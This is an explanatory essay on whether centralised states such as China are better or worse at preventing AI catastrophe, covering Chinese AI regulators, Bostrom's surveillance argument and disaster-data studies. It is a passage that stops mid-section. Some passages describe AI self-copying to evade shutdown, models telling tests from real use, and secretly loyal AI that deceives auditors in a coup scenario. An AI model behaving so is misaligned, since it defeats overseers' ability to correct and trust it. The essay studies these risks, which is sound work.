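# How centralised political systems respond to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

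## The question, and who governs AI in China

In a centralised political system, one party or leader holds final authority, and no independent court, press or election can overrule it. One question in AI governance is whether such a state is better or worse at preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI than a state that divides power. China is the main case because it is the only centralised state whose companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

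### What "centralised" covers

The word joins five features that need not go together. Each might help or hinder on its own.

*Concentrated authority* is the power of a few people to settle a question for the whole state. In China, those people are the leaders of the Communist Party. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan maps the bodies that make Chinese AI policy. He separates Party organs from government ones but says the Party holds the real power, which it exercises through reporting lines or through Party committees inside government organisations. A small leadership can act fast, but it can also persist in a mistake because nobody outside it has the authority to reverse its decisions.

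*State direction of firms* means that the government steers companies, many of them private, through plans, money, licences and pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's approach to AI partly to its experience with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced under a state-led model. Sometimes the state owns the company itself. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* describes a new, centrally run enterprise that will pool data across regions and industries. A government with this much leverage could order every developer to stop, but it also wants those developers to succeed, and any rule that slows them down conflicts with that aim.

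*Surveillance capacity* means the cameras, identity checks, network monitoring and staff used to watch people and organisations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders first understood AI partly through its use in surveillance. Such tools might expose a group assembling a weapon, but a street camera cannot show what a model in a data centre can do.

*Weak privacy protection against the state* means that laws and judges do little to stop officials from seeing what their surveillance capacity lets them see. China does have a Personal Information Protection Law, and its courts apply it to AI products. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, cites a Beijing Internet Court ruling that the law protects the facial data in face-swapping apps. Such a ruling restrains a company, but without independent courts, citizens have no comparable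 way to restrain a security agency that wants the same data.

The last feature, *control of public information*, covers censorship and the limits on what journalists, scientists and ordinary users may publish. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of the country's binding AI regulations so far. These controls could keep instructions for a weapon offline, but they could also stop a warning about a dangerous model from reaching anyone able to act on it.

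### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or damage on a national or global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science on the three most discussed classes of danger. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the report. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so AI systems in late 2026 can do at least what it describes.

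The first class is biological and chemical weapons. A person with no laboratory training might, for example, use a model to get expert instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices in this way. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still limit what novices can do.

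The second risk is cyberattack. An attacker could use an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to find and exploit flaws in the programs that run a power grid. In one competition, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and government-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

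Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means testing could miss a dangerous capability.

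Chinese officials speak about these dangers, but usually as part of longer lists of risks. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) summarises an official's essay that China's internet regulator published in September 2026. The essay lists cyberattacks and autonomous weapons alongside false content, data leaks, the manipulation of public opinion and legal liability. Officials' statements can also be hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing a system from escaping human control, or stopping a chatbot from discussing forbidden political topics.

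### Notice, decide, comply

To prevent a catastrophe, a state has to learn of the danger, decide to act and enforce its decision. Suppose a company is about to publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the model gives working help with a nerve agent. An engineer, an outside tester or an inspector has to notice this, and the news has to reach an office with the power to act. That office then has to decide to act, possibly against the wishes of colleagues whose job is to promote the industry. Finally, the company and any competitors with similar models have to comply, and the state needs a way to check that they have. All of this must happen before an open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

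The five features affect different steps. Surveillance and information control mostly affect noticing, concentrated authority affects deciding, and state direction of firms affects compliance. A state can therefore be strong at one step and still fail. For example, a leadership that could quickly halt a project cannot use that power if nobody tells it the project exists.

### The Chinese bodies

The Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, and the Politburo, whose Standing Committee contains the most senior leaders, are at the top. They oversee each policy field through Party commissions. The State Council, the government's cabinet, is led by Premier Li Qiang and issued the two main plans for developing AI, in 2017 and 2025. Sheehan observes that bodies at this level give direction and approval but seldom work out the details of rules. Nearly all of China's AI regulations come from the tier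 below.

The most important regulator in that tier is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and public AI services. It runs filing, the registration and security assessment that a public generative AI service must pass before launch. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the leadership. Two technical organisations work under it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes AI safety standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, coordinates work on cybersecurity threats.

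The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, oversees computing infrastructure and data policy, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though nobody has formally announced this role. According to Legal 500, however, the CAC has the central coordinating role. The two accounts may describe different work, with the NDRC coordinating policy and the CAC supervising online services, but the disagreement illustrates the limits of what outsiders can establish. Sheehan labels parts of his map informed speculation.

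The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates industry, and it co-signs the CAC's AI rules. It can also take the lead, as it did in April 2026 when it and nine other agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), develops ways to test and certify "trustworthy AI", according to a Carnegie Endowment account (2022) that predates the current generation of models.

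Three other ministries have narrower parts:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where AI is heading and funds major research. Since 2023 it has housed the office of a Party commission on science.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology. In October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, and its spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.
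- The Ministry of State Security is the foreign intelligence service. Sheehan mentions its involvement in testing that relates to cyber vulnerabilities.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was China's first attempt at an AI safety institute. It is a group of existing institutions and is not formally part of the government. Sheehan does not consider it equivalent to the British or American institutes in design or mandate.

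China's leading AI developers are companies. ABC Color lists the young firms DeepSeek and Moonshot, the internet giants Alibaba and Tencent, and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and goes by Z.AI abroad. ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, also builds large models. ABC Color reported that by September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had come close to the most advanced American systems. Many Chinese developers compete by releasing open-weight models, so a lapse in Beijing's oversight could have effects well outside China.

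### What binds and what does not

Chinese documents on AI range from statutes to speeches, and foreign commentary often treats them alike. Their legal force runs in this order:

| Level | Issuing body | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Regulation | State Council; below it, ministries and the CAC through departmental rules | Binding, within the limits of the laws above |
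| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration of China | Binding in its field |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration of China | Not binding, though regulators consult it when they judge compliance |
| Framework | Technical bodies such as TC260 | None, though it may guide later standards |
| Speech | Leaders and officials | None |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking among the upper levels. Article 72 requires the State Council to follow the constitution and the laws when it makes regulations. Article 91 requires ministries to follow the laws and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders.

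China's national laws contain little on AI. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. It covers research support, infrastructure, ethics and risk monitoring, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Legal 500 notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies. The obligations that apply in practice are in lower-level rules, mainly the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. These measures apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. They therefore do not cover a developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house, although loss of control could begin there. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how companies must label AI-generated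 content. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses catastrophic dangers but is not binding.

China has no comprehensive AI law, as Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) confirmed in December 2026. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, told a press conference that the government would speed up comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). His promise belongs in the bottom row of the table until the legislature passes a law.

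A single document can span several rows. The October 2026 proposal on AI exports was a draft, open for comment for a month, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the same announcement immediately required exports of the technologies on the draft list to be registered. Legal force is also a poor guide to political weight. A speech by Xi creates no legal duty, but every ministry answers to the Party he leads, and officials may respond to the speech sooner than to a standard. A binding rule may also change very little if no inspector checks compliance.

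### One main case

Evidence from China is a limited guide to how centralised states in general respond. China has all five features at once, so its record alone is not enough to determine which of them produced a given success or failure. It is also unusually large and rich in technical talent. A smaller one-party state might have the same concentration of power but lack the staff to test a frontier model.

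China's position in the AI race, as well as its centralised political system, could explain much of what its government does. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT's release, an alarming gap with the United States led China's leadership to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. A democracy in second place might have relaxed its rules too. China has not yet averted or suffered an AI catastrophe, so researchers must study how its institutions notice risks, make decisions and enforce them, and look for outcomes in other hazards that centralised states have already faced, such as epidemics and industrial accidents.

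## Theory: how central power and surveillance could lower or raise the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that preventing catastrophe could require far more surveillance and central power. Critics reply that central power hides danger from the people who have to act on it, and that these measures could be as bad as the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

### A vulnerable world

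In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it cannot be put back in the urn. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million would want to use one, and they would destroy many cities.

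The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

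- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, which call for different remedies:

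| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Rules that states agree on and enforce |
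| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though it offers weak protection |

AI could fall into several rows. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen resembles easy nukes. Bostrom himself places a race to build superintelligent machines in type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A model that escapes human control after careful testing found no problem would be closer to the hidden flaw.

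Bostrom's case for surveillance starts from "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which people could make nuclear weapons from materials found in every home. A state could not confiscate those materials or deter someone willing to die, so it would have to catch people while they were preparing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Because a state might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery, it would have to build the system before it knew what to look for.

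Domestic policing would not be enough, because if one person with a pathogen could kill billions, any state that failed to watch its population would endanger all the others. If the danger comes from states racing each other, Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much. It might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A centralised state such as China may therefore have more capacity for preventive policing, but like any other state, it cannot order a foreign laboratory to stop.

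Bostrom describes the Panopticon without judging whether surveillance and world governance would be desirable overall, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It does not support surveillance aimed mainly at dissidents, unless the same cameras and staff can also find someone growing a pathogen. He suggests starting with narrower measures that open states can also take, such as background checks in some laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

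Bostrom himself says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, a state would accept the drawbacks of the Panopticon to protect itself against a danger that never comes.

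### Speed, command over firms and elections

A small leadership can decide quickly. In the easy-nukes story, the American president has to win political support for closing every university physics department without explaining why, and then hope the Supreme Court upholds the ban. A leadership that answers to no court or legislature avoids both obstacles, which could matter a great deal if the warning comes days before the disaster.

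However, a quick order achieves little without trained inspectors to carry it out. Speed can also serve the wrong goal. Bostrom recounts that after Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear fission, the United States launched the Manhattan Project to build a bomb as fast as possible. An elected government acted quickly and secretly, and in doing so created the danger. A centralised government that fears losing an AI race could do the same.

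Command over firms offers a different advantage. Suppose *n* developers each have a dangerous model and a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they decide separately and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Bostrom and his co-authors call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A government that can veto any release adds a check that every developer has to pass. It could also end a race among its own companies by ordering them all to slow down, so that no company falls behind by being careful.

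How much the veto lowers the risk depends on how well the government judges when to use it. If the government relies on the developer's own tests, it will repeat the developer's mistakes. If it pushes all its companies to catch up with a foreign rival, it gives them the same reason to cut corners, so their errors are no longer independent.

The third supposed advantage is freedom from elections. Precautions cost money now, and voters seldom notice a disaster that was prevented, so a politician who faces re-election within a few years gains little from taking them. A leader who expects to rule for decades could accept the cost. Elections can also bring populists to power, and Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, thinks populism makes long-term risks worse. According to an Independent Institute review of his book, he argues that populists see politics as a struggle between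 ordinary people and a crooked elite, and that they tend to ignore experts' warnings, attack the agencies that would have to respond, and distrust international organisations.

Yet a ruler who never faces an election can also dismiss experts, and he may be just as impatient as an elected politician. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, model a dictator whose citizens overthrow him if they decide he is incompetent. They judge him by their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. Such a ruler needs growth now and would be reluctant to slow a technology that promises it. He also has a strong reason to hide a narrow escape from disaster, because it would be evidence that he is incompetent.

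### Bad news and the dictator's informants

Officials lower down have their own reasons for hiding danger. If an official learns that a project under his supervision is unsafe, reporting it will certainly harm his career, for example through blame or a lost promotion. Silence will harm it only if a disaster happens and his superiors trace it to him. If *c* is the harm from reporting, *q* is the probability that a disaster happens and is traced to him, and *D* is the harm from the punishment, an official who cares only about his career will stay silent whenever *c* is greater than *q* × *D*.

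By this calculation, officials have the least reason to report problems that could lead to a rare catastrophe. The probability *q* is tiny, and *D* has a ceiling, because a state cannot punish an official more severely for a silence that killed a million people than for one that killed ten. Harsher punishment may not help, because it raises *c* as well as *D* if superiors also punish people who admit to problems in their own area.

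Employees of companies and officials in democracies face the same temptation. But an engineer in an open state can take the warning to a journalist, a court or an opposition politician, and each may gain from making it public. In a centralised state, the hierarchy that wants to suppress the warning also controls most of these channels.

A ruler who understands this can look for other sources of information. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model his choice in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*. The ruler wants his officials to do their jobs well but cannot see whether they do. Without competitive elections or a separation of powers, he has to rely on either a central agency, such as a secret service, or the media. The secret service may collude with the officials it watches, and preventing this is costly. Free media constrain officials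 by gathering information from many people, but they can also help citizens coordinate against the ruler.

In simplified form, the ruler should allow free media when *B* is greater than *r* × *V*, where *B* is his gain from better-behaved officials, *r* is the added risk of overthrow, and *V* is the value to him of staying in power. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin use a fuller model, which follows the players over time, to predict that a ruler with plenty of natural resources, such as oil, has little reason to tolerate a free press. He gets his income however badly his officials perform, so *B* is small. They found this prediction consistent with data that compare countries and follow them over time.

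In the model, some dictators have good reason to allow criticism, which partly answers the claim that dictators are bound to be badly informed. China imports most of its oil, and its leaders depend on productive companies and capable officials, so by the same logic they have a motive to let some bad news through. But they would gain most from reports about local officials and have most to fear from reports that discredit the leadership itself, which could easily include news that a flagship national AI project is dangerous.

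AI could also make free media less useful to the ruler. A system that reads officials' messages might monitor them as a secret service would, but without taking bribes. If AI came to do much of the work in the economy, the ruler's income might depend as little on human officials as an oil-state ruler's does. Both points extend the model beyond the oil economies it was built for. A monitoring system would also still miss dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

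### Famine and the free press

A ruler who knows about a disaster may still choose to do nothing. The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine, including *Development as Freedom* (1999), covers both this problem and the lack of information. Sen argues that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports the first signs of hunger, and elections and open criticism put pressure on the government to respond. A government that tries can usually prevent a famine quite cheaply, for example by paying people to do public works so that they can buy food. Rulers who face neither voters nor a free press can let people starve, since they will not go hungry themselves. One of Sen's main examples is China's famine of 1958–61, in which inflated harvest reports also misled the leadership.

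Sen's argument about famine applies only partly to AI. A famine develops over months and is easy to recognise, but journalists cannot see what an AI model is able to do, and a dangerous one might cause a catastrophe before anyone could report on it. Sen also observed that democratic India prevented famines but tolerated chronic hunger, which makes less dramatic news. A danger that grew slightly with each new model might similarly escape attention.

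A dictator can eat well during a famine, but he could die in a pandemic or lose his power to an AI system that nobody can control. He therefore has a personal reason to prevent these disasters even if no voter can punish him. This weakens Sen's point about the will to act, but the dictator still has to find out about the danger in time.

### A mistake that nobody can overrule

A leader can be well informed and still be wrong. He might, for example, dismiss warnings about a model as a foreign trick to slow his country down. Where power is divided, a court, a legislature or the next government might stop work on the model, but in a centralised state the work continues until he changes his mind or loses power.

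Adding independent bodies can make a country safer or less safe, depending on how many must agree to stop a project. Suppose that any one of *k* bodies can halt a project, and that each overlooks the danger with probability *m*. If their errors are independent, all of them overlook it with probability *m*ᵏ, so each extra body makes the country safer. Now suppose that stopping the project takes a new law, which all *k* bodies must approve, and that each does so independently with probability *a*. The law passes with probability *a*ᵏ, so each extra body makes the project harder to stop. Divided power therefore helps most where one institution can stop a dangerous project by itself, and least where companies may release whatever they like until several institutions agree on a ban.

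Centralised power also raises the question of who should decide how much danger is acceptable. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of academic research on human extinction, argues that scholars should state their moral and factual assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. The same reasoning applies to governments. Whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of mass death is partly a question of values, and if leaders decide it in private, nobody else can challenge their assumptions.

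### An invented example

The arguments so far suggest that central power and surveillance could either lower or raise the risk, and a simple calculation can show how these effects might balance. Imagine two states in which a company is about to release an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen. The states and numbers are invented. Each state has to notice the danger, decide to act and make the company comply, so its chance of success is the product of the three probabilities.

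In the centralised state, a warning has to pass through three layers of officials, each of which forwards it with a probability of 0.8, so it reaches the leadership with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The leadership then reaches a decision with a probability of 0.9, and companies comply with the same probability. The open state is better at noticing the risk, because warnings can reach it by many routes, but worse at deciding and at making companies obey.

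| State | Notice | Decide | Comply | Chance of averting the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, each layer forwards at 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Centralised, each layer forwards at 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

The centralised state starts with a slightly better chance than the open state, but if each layer becomes a little less willing to forward warnings, that chance falls from 0.41 to 0.28, well below the open state's. The two states have equal chances when each layer forwards warnings with a probability of about 0.78. No researcher could measure officials' honesty precisely enough to tell whether a real government is above or below 0.78.

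The example also suggests that a centralised state would gain more from giving warnings another route to its leaders than from making those leaders more responsive. If its leaders always acted on the warnings they received, its chance would rise only from 0.41 to 0.46. A hotline that bypassed the hierarchy and caught 30% of warnings, independently of whether officials passed them on, would raise it to 0.53.

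Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. If all three layers respond to the same political signal, they will tend to forward or suppress a warning together. In the extreme case, where they always act together, the warning gets through with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.512, and the state's overall chance rises to 0.65. On the other hand, the fear that makes companies obey may also make officials hide bad news, so a real state might be unable to have both high compliance and honest reporting.

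The example leaves out timing, and a warning can come too late. It also leaves out false alarms, which a state that acts readily will suffer more often. Finally, it assumes that the government is trying to prevent the disaster, but the government could be the cause.

### When the remedy is itself a catastrophe

Totalitarianism is a form of autocracy that forces people to submit completely to the state. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. A totalitarian regime that controlled the world and never fell would be a catastrophe by almost any standard, and measures against other catastrophes could help create one.

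The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, was one of the first to analyse totalitarianism as a global catastrophic risk. In a post for Econlib (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the figure involves guesswork. He also warned that turning to world government to handle other global risks could make this greater one more likely.

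*Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical ways totalitarian regimes end. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan treated succession as the key to how long a regime lasts. He argued that a totalitarian state with free neighbours must either fall behind them or expose its future leaders to outside influences that may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours and so would not face this choice. He therefore saw great danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession and in any movement towards world government.

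Advanced AI might be such a technology. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a ruler could use AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future, potentially keeping power indefinitely. They add that other states could still prevent this if he controlled only one country. In this respect, a centralised state that coexists with others is therefore less dangerous than the global authority that would best address Bostrom's worry about races between states.

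Bostrom accepts that building a surveillance system in advance risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He adds that designers could require several independent parties to approve each use, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. These safeguards are difficult to apply in a centralised state, where the leadership can overrule any party whose approval it needs. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that monitoring regimes could fall into totalitarian hands. But it does not consider lasting totalitarianism particularly likely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

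The disagreement is over whether extra surveillance would prevent more expected harm from other catastrophes than it would add through the risk of permanent tyranny. If it would, it is worthwhile, but nobody can yet make that comparison with confidence. Caplan's 5% is a guess at the risk of permanent tyranny, and Bostrom leaves open the probability of the other catastrophes.

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with a faster route to tyranny, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their ability to refuse limits what he can do. AI that surpasses human experts could remove this limit in three ways:

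- *Singular loyalty:* Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- *Secret loyalty:* The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve the state but secretly serve him. These systems then pass the loyalty on to the next generation of AI that they help to design.
- *Exclusive access:* A few people keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves, so nobody else can match them.

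Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger of centralised AI development with a fictional American project that puts all frontier AI work under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him and has them hide a loyalty to him in everything they build. The armed forces adopt the systems, and his robots eventually surround the White House. Outside testers find nothing, because no rival has AI good enough to detect the deception. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Their advice conflicts with the argument for state command over firms. Merging a country's AI projects could end a domestic race, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the skill to check it.

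All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Secret and singular loyalties matter most once governments and armies rely on such AI. Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. They recommend auditing AI for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, strengthening legislative oversight and widening access to the best systems.

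They say the danger exists in both democracies and autocracies, but that their analysis of countermeasures is specific to democracies. A centralised state could buy AI from several suppliers and audit its models. But it could not rely on a legislature to restrain the leader, and a leader who already holds final authority would not need a coup to replace officials with obedient AI. He would still have reason to fear AI that is secretly loyal to a general or a company director. A centralised state might therefore guard vigorously against AI that threatens its leader, but do little about AI that lets him rule without the people he now depends on.

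## Earlier hazards: disasters, concealment and political system

Economists and political scientists have studied how governments handle floods, epidemics, workplace accidents and air pollution. Their work partly tests the theory that officials in centralised states suppress warnings. The theory is hard to test mainly because a government that hides a danger also falsifies the data researchers need. The best studies therefore compare official figures with evidence officials could not easily alter, such as satellite images.

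### Deaths from natural disasters

A country's political system may affect how many people die in natural disasters. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Kahn (2005) compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had no fewer disasters than poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Deaths were also lower in democracies and in countries with better institutions.

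Kahn's comparison cannot show that democracy itself saved lives, because democracies also tend to be richer and better administered. Dishonest reporting is a smaller problem for his conclusion, since if autocracies conceal some of their deaths, the true difference is larger than the one he measured.

Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, tried to separate some of these influences. They used satellite data on 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018 and compared death tolls, accounting for how severe each flood was, how long it lasted and how many people were in its path. Countries with accountable and effective governments lost fewer people, but armed conflict predicted deaths better than most measures of government. The political measures overlap so much that the researchers could not rank them with confidence, and the death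 tolls came from reports on the ground rather than from satellites.

In a plain-language summary, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, Vesco and colleagues estimate that flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand's democracy, institutions and peace. The estimate combines all three factors, so it does not show the effect of democracy alone.

Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) found in *Gimme Shelter* that democracy was associated with fewer people affected by disasters only where institutions were of high quality. In *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Costa (2012) asked whether governments that abuse human rights prepare more thoroughly because they expect little foreign help. Costa found that deaths were lowest in the least and the most repressive countries, and highest in between. Very repressive governments may prepare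 well, but they are also the best placed to hide deaths, and reported tolls are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

These results are a weak guide to China, because many autocracies that do badly in disasters have weak administrations or civil wars, and China has neither.

### Counting the dead of COVID-19

COVID-19 struck almost every country within a few months, and by official counts autocracies had fewer deaths than democracies. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes two competing explanations. The "efficient autocracies" hypothesis is that governments with little regard for civil liberties could slow the spread of the disease by imposing lockdowns. The "biased autocracies" hypothesis is that autocracies reported a smaller share of their deaths.

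Researchers can compare these explanations using excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from any cause minus the number normally expected. Suppose a country expects 100,000 deaths in a year, records 130,000 and attributes 10,000 of them to COVID-19. Its excess mortality is 30,000, which is 20,000 more than its official COVID-19 count. A health ministry can shrink the official count just by narrowing the definition of a COVID-19 death, for example by leaving out people who died at home. Falsifying total deaths is harder because, as the Cato Institute points out, each death appears in many independent registers.

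Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared official COVID-19 deaths with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths in up to 175 countries. Democracies reported many more deaths than autocracies, but they found no clear overall difference in estimated actual deaths. Among high-capacity states, meaning those with the staff and organisation to carry out their policies, democracies had fewer actual deaths. This finding is relevant to China, a high-capacity autocracy. According to estimates they cite, up to three times as many people died there early in the pandemic as the government reported.

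Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, controlled for influences on the gap such as the infection rate, population age, vaccination and national income, and found that it was larger on average in autocracies. They take this as a sign of falsification.

Honest governments can also have a gap between reported deaths and excess mortality. Excess mortality includes people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent deaths from influenza. Many poorer countries also count deaths too slowly for a direct calculation, so researchers rely on modelled estimates. Knutsen and Kolvani warn that the figures for any single country should be interpreted with care. The two studies give good reason to distrust the apparent success of autocracies as a group, but they cannot measure how much a given government lied.

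### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments may also exaggerate good news. Satellites record a country's brightness at night, which tends to rise as its economy grows. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, worked out how to use this to improve growth estimates for countries with poor statistics.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to look for exaggeration. In simplified form, his test is:

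growth in official GDP = (*b* + *s* × *A*) × growth in lights

Here *A* measures how authoritarian a country is, *b* is the normal relationship between lights and GDP, and *s* is the extra GDP growth that more authoritarian governments report for the same growth in lights. If all governments were equally honest, and lights tracked their economies equally well, *s* would be zero. Martinez found that *s* was positive and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 3% would typically report about 4%.

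Lights might track GDP differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as more industry or fewer homes with electricity. Martinez tested several such explanations in an earlier draft and found that they did not account for the pattern. He also found that the difference widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. However, the 35% figure is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one country.

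Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade, and exaggerate public investment and government consumption instead. This suggests that outside checks can make an autocratic government more honest, but only about what outsiders can measure.

According to the Becker Friedman Institute, all governments have reasons to exaggerate growth, but strong democracies have checks and balances to discourage it. The institute cites the Soviet census of 1937 as an extreme example of what can happen without them. The results displeased the leadership, and the state executed the officials responsible.

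### Death ceilings and automatic monitors

Studies within China avoid some of the problems of comparing very different countries. In 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked missing promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

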